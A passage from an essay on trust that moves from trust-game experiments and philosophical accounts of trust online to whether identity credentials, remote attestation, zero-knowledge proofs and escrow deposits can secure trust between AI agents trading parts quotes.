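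Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each sender for the lowest chance of getting $15 at which he would give up the sure $10, and called this his minimum acceptable probability. The actual chance stayed hidden until everyone had answered. If it was at least as high as the sender's figure, he took the gamble, and otherwise he got $10. His answer could not change the actual chance, so he had no reason to misstate his minimum. A sender who would accept a 40 per cent chance but claimed to need 60 would miss a 50 per cent chance he would have liked to take. In the trust game, the actual chance was the share of partners in the session who had chosen the even split. Nine of the 31 partners did so, about 29 per cent, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser put 29 white marbles among the 100 in the urn to match.

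If u is the value a sender puts on each outcome, he is indifferent between the sure $10 and the gamble at the probability p for which

u(10) = p × u(15) + (1 − p) × u(8).

Solving for p gives (u(10) − u(8)) / (u(15) − u(8)). For a sender who cares only about his expected earnings, p is 2/7, or about 0.29. If $8 from a partner who has cheated him feels worse than $8 from an urn, u(8) falls and p rises.

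Senders asked for 0.54 on average in the trust game, compared with 0.32 when the urn decided for both players and 0.37 when there was no partner. The most common answer was 0.75 in the trust game and 0.29 in each of the others. If value is measured in dollars, an answer of 0.54 implies that betrayal is worth about $4.10 to the sender, while an answer of 0.32 implies that a bad draw is worth about $7.65. On this rough calculation, being cheated is about $3.50 worse for a sender than losing the same money to the urn.

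Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran similar games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States (*Betrayal Aversion*, 2008). People again generally demanded better odds when another person decided the outcome. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. But protection against betrayal may not have the same effect everywhere. Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser found that people's willingness to trust responded more to the likelihood and cost of betrayal in Switzerland and the United States than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates (*The Elasticity of Trust*).

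Senders' expectations, rather than a dislike of betrayal, could explain the gap. In theory, a sender's minimum should not depend on what he expects the actual chance to be. But in *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, the same people stated lower minimums when they faced worse prospects. A sender who expected better odds from his partner than from an unknown urn might therefore have stated a higher minimum for the partner even if he did not mind betrayal. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to hold expectations constant across the games.

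### Trusting strangers against one's own expectations

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (2011) contrasted betrayal aversion with "principled trustfulness", the idea that people trust because they think they should. The psychologists Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer review the evidence for this view in *Trust versus Rationality* (2025). In their usual game, the sender can keep $5 or pass it on, in which case it becomes $20. The partner then either returns $10 or keeps everything.

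Researchers asked senders how likely the partner was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need before staking $5 on a lottery that paid $10. A sender who acted on these answers would pass the money on only if the first figure was at least as high as the second. In two early studies, about twice as many senders passed the money on as their answers warranted.

| | First study | Second study |
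|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that the partner would return money | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning required for the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Senders whose own answers justified passing the money on | 30% | 30% |
| Senders who passed it on | 64% | 56% |
| Partners who returned money | 79% | 90% |

Dunning and colleagues think that senders are following a norm of respect. Keeping the $5 would imply that the partner is dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult a stranger. To test this, they made some partners flip a coin instead of deciding. This slightly improved the sender's odds, but the share of senders who passed the money on fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Senders also thought it less rude to keep the money when a coin would decide, which fits the explanation.

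The senders' feelings fit this explanation too. Those who expected to feel more tense or guilty about keeping the money than about passing it on were more likely to pass it on. This difference in feeling explained 13 per cent of the variation in their choices, and their expectations of the partner explained 9 per cent, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Senders said they would feel betrayed if the partner kept everything, but the strength of the betrayal they expected to feel did not predict their choices. In another study, 41 per cent of the senders who trusted said they did not want to or were ambivalent.

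The coin experiment seems to contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose senders were more willing to take a chance on an urn than on a person, but the two experiments asked senders for different things. Dunning's senders had to say yes or no to a particular partner. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's senders named a number, which the experimenters compared with the behaviour of all the partners in the session, so senders could name a high number without accusing anyone in particular. Perhaps people dislike the prospect of betrayal but feel unable to act on that dislike when refusing would insult their partner. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly, and the finding that expected feelings of betrayal do not predict choices counts somewhat against it.

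Dunning and colleagues also report an unpublished comparison between a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. The second game had the same payoffs as the trust game, so it was not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. In two studies with 121 and 97 students, 63 and 56 per cent took the risk in the trust game, but only 31 and 36 per cent did in the other. When the experimenters explained afterwards that the games were largely equivalent, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. The students do not seem to have thought of the trust game as a bet.

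These findings make it harder to infer trust from behaviour. Hardin would say that a sender who passes the money on out of politeness is taking a risk without trusting. The size of the sums may also matter. When asked why they had passed the money on, senders most often answered, "It's only $5." The small sum cannot be the whole explanation, because they had turned down a lottery for the same $5, but people might care less about insulting a stranger if they stood to lose a month's wages.

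### Trust and assurance

Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about what their partner stands to gain or lose. In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan*, Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguished two grounds for expecting someone to cooperate. Assurance is the expectation that the other person's incentives will make them cooperate. Trust depends on a view of the other person's character and intentions, and in the Yamagishis' theory it involves judging people somewhat more favourably than one's limited information about them warrants.

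Toshio Yamagishi later illustrated assurance with a rhyme in which Japanese children promise to swallow a thousand needles if they lie. He imagined a man with a device in his throat that releases the needles whenever he breaks a promise. Anyone who knows about the device can count on the man to keep his promises without knowing whether he is honest. Much of what Hardin calls trust, such as the farmer's confidence in the neighbour who borrows her baler, would also be assurance in this sense.

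The Yamagishis surveyed 1,136 people in Japan and 501 in the United States. The Americans expressed more trust in people generally, while the Japanese thought it more useful to deal with others through personal relations. This was surprising because, as Yamagishi notes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, people generally believe that trust is high in Japanese society, particularly in business. The Yamagishis' explanation was that stable relationships provide assurance, because each side would lose future business by cheating. People who mostly deal with long-standing partners may have little chance to learn which strangers are trustworthy.

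A survey of two countries cannot show that stable relationships cause low trust in strangers, and people in the two countries may understand the questions differently. Experiments have tested parts of the theory. *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty* (Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues, 1996) found, as predicted, that people were more likely to stay with one partner when social uncertainty was greater, and that people with low trust in others did so more often than those with high trust. A third prediction failed. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe) then confirmed the first two predictions in experiments in both countries. These results show that people use committed relationships to cope with the danger of exploitation, especially if they expect little of strangers, but they do not establish that assurance weakens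 trust.

### When a contract disappears

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan examined more directly what people learn from a partner whose cooperation is secured. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes their 2002 experiment. The sender had $8 to keep or pass on. If she passed it on, it became $24, and her partner could split this evenly or keep $20, leaving her $4. A sender who cares only about expected earnings should pass the money on if she thinks the probability p of an even split is greater than one half, since 12p + 4(1 − p) is then greater than 8.

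The participants played four rounds. Some learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds, then learned that the partner had rejected the contract. All of them passed the money on while the contracts were in force, but only about 40 per cent did once the contracts were gone. Among participants who never had a contract, about 86 per cent passed the money on at the start, with no such fall in the third round.

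Malhotra and Murnighan explained the difference by what participants inferred from their partner's behaviour. Senders without contracts could treat an even split as a sign that the partner was trustworthy, while senders with contracts tended to attribute it to the contract and so learned little about the partner from two good rounds.

A simple calculation shows that this inference is sound. Suppose that half of all partners are trustworthy and always split the money evenly, while the others do so one time in four when no contract binds them. After two even splits without a contract, the chance that a partner is trustworthy rises from 50 per cent to 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Under a binding contract, both kinds of partner split the money evenly every time, so the chance stays at 50 per cent however many even splits there are.

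Hidden evidence explains only part of the fall in trust. If the contract rounds had taught participants nothing, they should have trusted their partner in round three about as often as the other group trusted a stranger in round one, but they did so far less often. One reason may be that the partner had rejected the contract. Someone who intends to split the money evenly loses nothing by being bound to do so, so the refusal suggests that the partner intends something else. An experimenter could separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of losing the contract by having the contracts expire without anyone rejecting them.

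Malhotra and Murnighan suggest using nonbinding agreements. These state what each party expects but leave the parties free to break them, so a partner who keeps one gives some evidence about himself. In *Norms and Contracting* (2011), Kessler and Leider let participants make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to take the action that was best for the pair. In three of the games, the handshake alone worked at least as well as any other contract. Kessler and Leider think the handshake established a norm that people dislike breaking.

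### Setting a minimum

A control can also change how people behave while it is in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), a principal depended on an agent, in the economist's sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chose how many points to give the principal, who received two for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount.

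A purely selfish agent would give nothing unless the principal set a minimum, and then would give only that minimum, so a principal facing such agents should always set one. Yet most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of about 17.5 points under control, compared with about 23 when left free, so control reduced the principal's earnings from about 46 to 35. A minimum of 5 did more damage, while a minimum of 20 made the selfish agents give enough to offset most of what the others withheld. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Dunning's senders may have been trying to avoid giving this impression.

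Economists who later repeated the original game found mostly small hidden costs, and said that their results largely conflicted with the earlier ones. But when they asked their participants how motivated they would be in imagined workplaces, the answers were much like those in the original study. In an extension, they paid 228 participants a flat fee whatever they chose in the game, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to resent control more readily when acting on that resentment doesn't affect anyone's earnings. This is a reason to be cautious about questionnaires on the subject and about strong claims based on the original experiment.

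Other experimenters have reproduced the effect and found conditions that weaken it. In a version with informal agreements, it disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. The effect also seems to be weaker when people consider the control legitimate, for example because it protects money the principal already has. Agents may therefore be reacting to the suggestion that they in particular need watching. This would explain why few people take offence at a rule that applies to everyone, such as a shop's requirement that all its cashiers count the till.

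Like a binding contract, a minimum also hides an agent's motives. An agent who gives exactly 10 points when the minimum is 10 may be selfish, or may be generous but resent the requirement. The principal cannot tell which, though she could have if she had set no minimum.

### Contracts in longer dealings

Organisation researchers disagree about whether contracts generally crowd out trust. Some think contracts make exchange possible but keep trust from developing. Others argue that contracts clarify each side's role and give partners a chance to learn about each other. The evidence supports both views. In one laboratory market, better opportunities to enforce contracts produced large gains from trade when trust was already high, and more trust produced large gains only when enforcement was also good.

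Part of the disagreement may come from treating trust as a single thing. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth separate confidence that someone will perform a task reliably from confidence that they share one's values. They argue that formal rules and contracts address only doubts about reliability. For example, a supplier who has missed several deadlines may reassure a customer by accepting a penalty for lateness. A penalty cannot give the same reassurance to a customer who suspects that the supplier does not care about safety, because that customer is worried about how the supplier will act where the penalty does not apply.

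Malhotra and Lumineau, in *Trust and Collaboration in the Aftermath of Conflict*, studied 102 disputes between firms. They distinguished control clauses, which restrict what the other firm may do, from coordination clauses, which organize the work, for example by specifying who must inform whom. Control clauses were associated with more trust in the other firm's competence but less trust in its goodwill, and with a lower likelihood that the firms would continue to work together. Coordination clauses were associated with more trust in competence and a higher likelihood of continuing. Unlike most participants in the experiments, these firms had more than a few dollars at stake and knew each other well. But firms that already doubt each other probably write more control clauses, so the lower trust may have come before the contract.

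The laboratory results are limited because most come from single meetings between strangers, with small sums at stake. The loss of effort under control also depends on people resenting being distrusted, so a party that never took offence would not give less because someone had set a minimum. Control still removes evidence about motives whenever good and bad motives would lead to the same conduct under it, regardless of anyone's feelings.

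## From online security to AI agents, 2001 to 2026: what technical guarantees secure

Before AI agents could place orders, engineers had to make it safe for strangers to deal with one another online. Many assumed that people who felt secure would trust each other. In laboratory experiments, binding contracts did not build such trust, because they kept partners honest but revealed little about them. In the early years of online shopping, two philosophers argued that trust between strangers online faced similar obstacles.

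### Security in place of trust

Around 2000, businesses worried that fear of fraud would keep customers off the internet, and security experts worried about attacks on the network. Both hoped that passwords, encryption and monitoring would solve these problems. In *Securing Trust Online* (2001), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this vision "trust through security" and argued that it misunderstood trust.

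She grants that the vision looks plausible. People usually trust others because of their past conduct, reputation, character or role. Airline passengers trust the pilot partly because he is on the plane too, but mainly because of his role, since they know roughly how airlines train and license pilots. Much of this was missing online. People could hide who they were and could not see each other's faces or manner, and newer roles such as bulletin-board moderator had no settled duties. Security seemed to fill some of the gaps. Firewalls kept intruders out, digital signatures linked messages to known people or companies, and monitoring helped to catch wrongdoers.

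Nissenbaum's first objection is that security of this kind leaves no room for trust. Trusting someone means accepting that they could do harm and expecting that they won't. Security aims to make the harm impossible, and if it succeeds, there is no vulnerability left to accept. For example, a person facing a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe but doesn't trust the psychopath.

Nissenbaum makes a claim about causes as well as about what the word means. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had argued that trust can grow only where the other person has a chance to abuse it, because otherwise his good behaviour doesn't show whether he can be trusted. Nissenbaum adds that people who know they are being watched may lose some of their own motivation to behave well. She prefers the approach of a café that put up a small sign asking customers to be respectful of people waiting for tables at busy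 times. Customers can ignore the sign, so those who give up their tables promptly show some consideration.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had described trust as merely an imperfect substitute for information, one that nobody should miss once the information is available. Nissenbaum replies that to get certainty online, people would have to accept surveillance and limits on whom they deal with and what they do together. She thinks these sacrifices are worth making for banks and air travel, but not for politics, friendship or creative work. Her reply shows that certainty often requires large sacrifices, but not that anyone should prefer trust where the sacrifices are small.

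Her other objection is that security protects people too little. It keeps outsiders out, but much harm comes from people who are allowed in. In American murder cases where the police knew the relationship between killer and victim, only 22 per cent of the killers were strangers. Online, respectable companies tracked visitors and collected their personal details without permission, and firewalls did not stop them. Such conduct damages trust because people care about motives as well as results. Nissenbaum cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people's reactions to the police and courts depended more on the motives they attributed to officials than on whether they had won their cases.

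These objections are compatible only if we consider one act at a time. Perfect security would leave nothing to trust anyone with, but actual security leaves a lot, as the tracking companies show. A mechanism can therefore replace trust for the particular act it prevents, while people still need trust for everything else the other party might do. The experiments on control gave mixed results on whether controlling one act also damages trust in other matters.

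### Reliance without evidence

In *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, Pettit (2004) asked whether real people who know each other only online could come to trust one another. He concluded that they could rely on each other but could hardly ever have good reason to trust each other. Relying on someone, in his sense, means acting on a fairly confident belief about what they will do. If a stranger emails to suggest a meeting and the evidence makes it likely enough that he will turn up, going is a rational gamble.

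As in Pettit's later account with McGeer, the person who trusts also expects that relying on someone openly will give him an extra reason to do as she hopes. Pettit describes two grounds for that expectation. In primary trust, she believes that he is already loyal, virtuous, or prudent enough to see the long-term benefits of cooperating. In secondary trust, she believes that he wants others to think well of him. Her reliance shows that she considers him trustworthy, and if he lets her down, he will lose her good opinion and perhaps that of any witnesses. Relying on him can therefore make him more reliable.

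Pettit argues that people go on giving credit for good behaviour even when a desire for esteem may motivate it. He cites a well-known finding in psychology that people tend to explain what others do by their character, even when circumstances explain it just as well. This is his answer to the objection that the mechanism undermines itself, because nobody would earn esteem by keeping faith if everyone knew that people did so to win it.

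Offline, people judge someone's character from what Pettit calls face, frame and file: the person's expressions and gestures, how people they already know treat that person, and their memory of how the person has behaved over time. Pettit thinks people who meet only online have none of this evidence. They cannot see each other's faces, and anyone who vouches for a stranger may be another stranger. They cannot keep a file on anyone, because one person can use many addresses and imitate other people's. Pettit compares internet users to wearers of the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes its wearer invisible.

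Secondary trust then fails as well. Nobody online can tell who is trustworthy, and everybody knows this, so nobody will take a stranger's reliance as a sign of good opinion. The person relied on therefore has no esteem to protect. Pettit says that someone who relies on a stranger anyway will look like either an idiot or a trickster.

Pettit limited this conclusion to the internet as it then was. He also excluded invented online characters, since someone writing as an agony aunt might earn her readers' trust over the years. His argument depends heavily on how easily people could change their names, which is partly a technical matter. *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) argues that esteem still influences people who use pseudonyms, although they can escape a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms. If a name is difficult to discard, others can keep a record of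 what its user has done. Nissenbaum compares identity to a thread on which people string the history of their dealings. Of the security measures she discusses, reliable identification therefore seems the most likely to help trust grow.

Pettit also disagrees with the idea that certainty excludes trust. He thinks that a person can trust someone she is almost sure will not betray her, as long as the other person remains free to do so. On this view, trust is compatible with strong evidence about how the other party will behave, but not with removing that party's choice. A supplier that has been honest in a hundred deals could still cheat on the next one, whereas a shackled man cannot attack anyone. Some of the guarantees proposed for AI agents provide evidence, and others remove options.

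### AI agents and a parts list

Nissenbaum and Pettit considered people and organisations communicating through computers. Nissenbaum set aside trust in computer systems, which she preferred to call confidence. When two AI agents deal with each other, each agent's counterpart is a computer system.

How much one party can control depends on who governs the environment where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that a single organisation governs, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can inspect every agent in a system it governs alone, but in the other two it depends on what others agree to show it about their agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*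 (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents in open networks may have no shared system for identifying each other, keeping records or making payments, and may advertise abilities nobody can verify.

Engineers usually describe these as problems of trust. For example, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that agent-agent trust occurs when one agent relies on another's output. Most philosophers would call that reliance rather than trust.

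Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new pump, and its agent wants a quote from a supplier's agent for a list of parts. The list is confidential because a competitor could work out much of the design from it. It includes 500 stainless-steel brackets at $3.20 each, although zinc-plated ones at $1.90 would work just as well inside a dry casing. It also pairs metric bolts with imperial nuts, a mistake nobody at the manufacturer has noticed because the sizes are so similar. The manufacturer's agent can ask for four guarantees before it sends the list or accepts a quote.

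### A signed identity credential

The supplier creates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to an issuer, such as a trade registry. The issuer checks that the supplier is the company it claims to be and signs a credential, which is a statement linking the public key to the company's name. When the agents meet, the buyer's agent sends a random number that it has never used before, and the supplier's agent signs it with the private key. The buyer's agent checks this signature against the public key, checks the issuer's signature on the credential, and makes sure that the issuer has not withdrawn the credential. The supplier's agent later signs its quote in the same way.

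If the checks succeed, they establish that someone signed this quote with the private key that this issuer linked to this supplier. This assumes that nobody has stolen the key, that the issuer checked the supplier properly, and that nobody can forge the signatures. The checks do not show whether the signer was an AI agent or an employee, or whether they had authority to offer that price.

Computers can create and check signatures almost instantly, and websites have long used the same technique. It takes more work to check companies and to withdraw credentials when someone steals a key. Zhu and colleagues discuss decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on a central registrar. But arrangements for AI agents were still unsettled in August 2026, when Reid and colleagues listed identity standards for agents among the missing pieces that other controls depended on.

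### Remote attestation

Remote attestation shows which program holds a key. The supplier loads its agent into a protected area of a chip, where encryption keeps the machine's owner from reading the memory. As the agent loads, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip then uses a key certified by the chipmaker to sign the fingerprint, together with a random number from the buyer's agent and a new public key whose private half never leaves the protected area. The buyer's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it accepts. If both checks pass, it encrypts the parts list so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

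This establishes that *a genuine chip from this maker loaded the program with this fingerprint, and this public key belongs to that program*. The buyer must assume that the chipmaker is honest and that nobody has broken the chip's protection. The second assumption is a strong one, because the supplier or its cloud provider has the machine, and researchers with physical access to such chips have repeatedly extracted secrets from them.

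The buyer must also know what the accepted program does, because a fingerprint only identifies it. Even someone who has read the source code relies on the tools that turned it into a running program, a point that Pranav V and colleagues take from the computer scientist Ken Thompson. If the program has been reviewed and has no way to send the list elsewhere, the supplier cannot leak it while preparing the quote. The protection ends when the buyer places an order, because the supplier's warehouse must then know which parts to pack.

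By 2025, Intel and AMD sold server processors with protected areas, Nvidia sold AI chips with a similar feature, and cloud companies rented them out. The protection slows programs down, but usually not enough to make them impractical. The supplier may object more to having an outsider examine its program.

### A proof that the quote came from a committed model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the secret is the supplier's model, or more exactly its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short number c that fixes the weights w without revealing them. It calculates c from w and a secret random number s. When the model receives a parts list x and produces a quote y, the supplier also produces a proof that it knows a w and an s for which

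c = Commit(w, s) and y = f(w, x),

where f is the calculation that the model performs. The buyer's agent can check the proof using only c, x and y.

The proof establishes that the model fixed by this commitment produces this quote from this input. The supplier therefore cannot secretly substitute a cheaper model or raise the price by hand because this buyer seems desperate. The guarantee assumes that the proof system is sound and that the input x includes everything the model received. If the supplier could add a hidden instruction to charge this customer more, the price would be unfair even though the proof was valid. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the parties have to agree beforehand how to generate the random numbers.

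Unlike attestation, the proof doesn't require the buyer to trust a chipmaker. But it doesn't keep the list secret, because whoever constructs the proof normally needs to see the list. It also takes the most computing to produce of the four guarantees. In 2025, proofs for large language models still took far more computing than running the models, often minutes for a calculation that the model finished in seconds or less. The extra computing may be acceptable for a small pricing model or an occasional large order, but hardly for every message between two agents.

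### Escrow and forfeitable stakes

The supplier can also put down a deposit, which the buyer receives if the supplier breaks the terms. A third party called an escrow agent holds the money, or the supplier locks it in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. The parties agree what counts as a breach, who or what decides whether one has occurred, and when the deposit is returned.

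Before it sends the list, the buyer's agent can confirm that *this sum is locked and will go to the buyer if the agreed judge records this breach before this date*. It has to assume that the judge is honest and competent, or that the contract's code has no serious mistakes. It also has to assume that someone will discover the breach.

If a leak would bring the supplier a gain g, and the buyer would manage to prove it with probability q, then a deposit D deters a supplier that cares only about money if

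q × D > g.

Suppose a competitor would pay $2,000 for the parts list and the buyer could prove only one leak in ten. The deposit must then be more than $20,000. At 8 per cent annual interest, tying up that amount for thirty days costs the supplier about $130. The supplier can afford that for one order, but quoting for fifty such customers at once means tying up a million dollars.

Escrow is an old commercial service, and some blockchain networks already require participants to deposit stakes that they can lose. Zhu and colleagues discuss staking as one of several ways to influence how AI agents behave in open markets. Holding the money is easier than checking whether the conditions for releasing or forfeiting it have been met. A carrier can confirm a delivery, for example, but somebody has to investigate a suspected leak.

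### What the supplier's agent still decides

Suppose the buyer's agent obtains all four guarantees and all their assumptions hold.

| The buyer's concern | What is now certain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the quote | The holder of the supplier's certified key signed it | Whether the signer had authority to agree the terms |
| What handled the list | The program with the accepted fingerprint | Whether that program gives good advice |
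| How the price was reached | The committed model produced it from the stated input | Whether it is a good price |
| What happens after a leak | The deposit is locked and subject to the agreed rules | Whether anyone will discover and prove the leak |
| The stainless-steel brackets | Nothing | Whether the supplier's agent mentions the cheaper ones |
| The bolts and nuts | Nothing | Whether the supplier's agent points out the mismatch |

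The buyer has a good reason to want to hear about the cheaper brackets, which would save it $650, but the supplier may have an equally good reason not to mention them. The pump would still have the wrong nuts even if the supplier gave an accurate, properly signed quote for every item on the list, kept the list secret and recovered its whole deposit.

Better specifications could move some items out of the last column. The buyer could require a program that compares every bolt with its nut, and attestation would then show that the supplier was running it. But the buyer would have to think of that check first, and could then have checked the list itself. Finding a cheaper substitute also takes judgment. Whether zinc plating is good enough depends on where the bracket will go, which may not be on the list. Baier had the same difficulty with her plumber.

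Something can still be up to the supplier's agent even if the buyer knows exactly which program is running. The program and its input may determine the answer completely, but nobody can simply read a large model's weights and see whether it will point out mismatched nuts, so the buyer's agent remains uncertain about what the supplier's agent will do. Whether attested weights give evidence of a stable disposition is a separate question. Saying that the agent "decides" need not imply that it has motives. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" for behaviour that people would associate with planning in a human, without implying that the software has human-like intent.

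A shared record such as a blockchain cannot settle these matters either. It could preserve the supplier's advice unaltered for years even though the advice was mistaken. Zhu and colleagues, who favour blockchain as a basis for agent networks, say that it cannot determine whether a model has reasoned correctly or whether the information it retrieved is true.

### Whether guarantees secure only reliance

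One can argue that all technical guarantees secure reliance rather than trust. Trusting a counterpart means relying on its motive, and a technical guarantee works whatever that motive is. So relying on a guarantee does not itself involve trusting the counterpart.

The claim about guarantees needs a small correction, because a deposit influences only a supplier that wants its money back, while signatures and proofs hold whatever the supplier wants. A competitor that set up a false supplier to steal the pump's design might gladly forfeit $20,000. Still, all four guarantees can work without goodwill.

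That is enough for the argument to succeed on Baier's account of trust as reliance on goodwill. The deposit resembles the guards in her example of a shop where someone might poison the food, since it makes harm unprofitable for someone who may still wish to cause it. Attestation is more like a locked cabinet around the food. The protected party does not rely on anyone's goodwill in either case.

When a supplier offers attestation before the buyer asks for it, the buyer learns something about what the supplier intends, but very little about whether it has goodwill toward the buyer. A supplier that intended to sell the list would not want to run a program that keeps it secret, so the offer is some evidence against that plan. But a supplier that cares only about winning the order also has a reason to make the offer.

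For Hardin, the motive that matters for trust is usually an interest in continuing the relationship. A deposit doesn't create that interest, because the supplier would want its $20,000 back even if it never expected to deal with this buyer again. Hardin saw third-party guarantees as a way to secure good behaviour from people we would not otherwise trust. He observed that internet retailers don't need to trust customers who pay first, and that players of online games don't need to trust each other because the program limits their moves.

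Identity credentials are different, because a continuing relationship depends on being able to recognise the other party. Hardin thought that sudden withdrawal was a greater danger online, where a partner may disappear at any moment. The repeated game between the two farmers, with its gain r from honesty, gain t from cheating and discount factor d, can show how much this matters. Suppose a supplier that cheats can return under a new name for a cost k, and that buyers treat the new name as an ordinary newcomer. Cheating every time is then worth

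t + d(t − k)/(1 − d),

while honest dealing is worth r/(1 − d). Honesty is worth at least as much if k is at least (t − r)/d. With r = 2, t = 5 and d = 0.8, a new name has to cost at least 3.75. If new names are free, cheating is worth 25 and honesty only 10.

A credential that is expensive to replace can therefore give the supplier a reason to value its relationship with the buyer. The buyer trusts the supplier in Hardin's sense if it correctly believes that the supplier has this interest. The signature provides a necessary condition for trust but is not itself trust. In this example the interest belongs to the supplier's company, and whether the agent has interests of its own is a separate question.

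Guarantees help less on Jones's later account, in which a trustworthy party responds to being counted on. The four guarantees would work equally well if the supplier's agent gave no weight to the buyer's dependence. They can help only with communication. The buyer's agent could send a message saying that it is counting on the supplier's agent to point out mistakes, and a signed reply would prove that the message had arrived. This satisfies Pettit's requirement that the other party know about the reliance, but it doesn't ensure that the knowledge will affect what the supplier's agent does.

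Demanding guarantees may even interfere with trust of this kind. According to Pettit, relying on someone expresses a good opinion of them because it leaves you exposed if that opinion is wrong. A buyer that insists on proof of everything exposes itself very little and so expresses no good opinion. Faulkner, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the related point that if you need evidence that someone will do a thing before you believe they will, you do not trust them to do it. Few people would say that checking a signature rules out trust, but the point is more plausible for a buyer that will do nothing without a proof. Whether a demand for proof could affect an AI agent as it affects people depends on whether the agent responds to anything like esteem.

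Hawley rejects the claim that trust is reliance on a motive. On her account, trust depends on a commitment, and a signature is good evidence of one. If the supplier signs a promise to hold its price for thirty days, the buyer can rely on it to keep that promise, and this counts as trust whether the supplier acts from kindness, pride or fear of a lawsuit. So the argument fails on her account, and a signed commitment can be enough for trust.

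The other guarantees fit Hawley's account less well. If the attested program cannot send the list to anyone, the buyer depends on the chip and the program to keep it secret, and the supplier has little left to do to meet its commitment. The deposit is harder to classify, because a buyer might rely on the supplier to keep its word and treat the money as insurance, or ignore the promise and rely on the supplier's wish to recover the money. Cohen would count only the first as trust.

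Signatures also let a party make commitments that no mechanism could enforce. Suppose the supplier signs the statement "We will tell you about any mismatch we notice." No deposit could sensibly depend on this, because the buyer could hardly prove what the supplier's agent had noticed. But it is a commitment, and the buyer can rely on the supplier to meet it. It resembles the unenforceable handshake agreements that often worked well in Kessler and Leider's experiments. On Hawley's account, a signature that costs almost nothing could therefore support trust about the bolts and nuts, where the more expensive guarantees cannot help.

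Without a signed statement, it is unclear whether the supplier's agent has any such commitment. Hawley allows that people can acquire commitments by taking on a role, and a human sales engineer arguably has a duty to mention an obvious mismatch. Nissenbaum found in 2001 that even familiar roles such as shopkeeper lacked their usual backing online, and the role of an AI agent that prepares quotes is newer and less settled.

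A signature also does not show who is making the commitment. The obvious candidate is the supplier's company, which owns the key and which a court could hold to the commitment. But Hawley recommended speaking of the reliability of organisations rather than of trust in them. The buyer can trust the supplier's agent itself only if the agent can have commitments of its own, and holding a key does not show that it can.

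## Whether an AI agent can have goodwill, and whether a counterpart could tell

A sales engineer who noticed that a customer had paired metric bolts with imperial nuts might say so simply because she didn't want the customer to waste money. None of the four guarantees would make the supplier's agent do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent could have a motive like hers. Even if it could, the buyer's agent would need some way to tell whether the supplier's agent had one.

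### Arguments that AI systems have no motives

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that a patient can rely on an AI system that diagnoses her illness but cannot trust it. Baier, Hardin and Jones hold that trust depends on the other party's motives. Hatherley argues that AI systems have no motives, so trusting one would be like trusting the sun to rise. He adds that a doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on an obligation and deserves blame for neglecting it. When a diagnostic system makes a fatal mistake, people blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor.

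Hatherley more or less takes for granted that AI systems have no motives. That was reasonable for the systems he discussed, such as programs that look for eye disease in photographs, because they only label what they receive. An agent that looks for another supplier when the first one fails to deliver at least behaves as if it wanted something, so showing that it has no motives takes more argument.

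In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) accepts that programmers might give an AI system motivational states, but denies that it could feel satisfaction or suffering. On his argument, if the system feels nothing, then nothing matters to it, and the thought that someone is counting on it cannot move it. Ryan confines this argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, but it applies equally well to a more general agent, such as one that can negotiate, write software and book flights, if that agent also feels nothing.

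Ryan's argument depends on whether caring about someone requires feeling. A nurse may stay late with a frightened patient out of duty and feel very little for him that evening, and many people would still say that he can trust her. Ryan could reply that she is capable of feeling, and that doing her duty matters to her. Her case shows that a trustworthy person doesn't have to feel something on every occasion, but not that an agent that has never felt anything could have goodwill.

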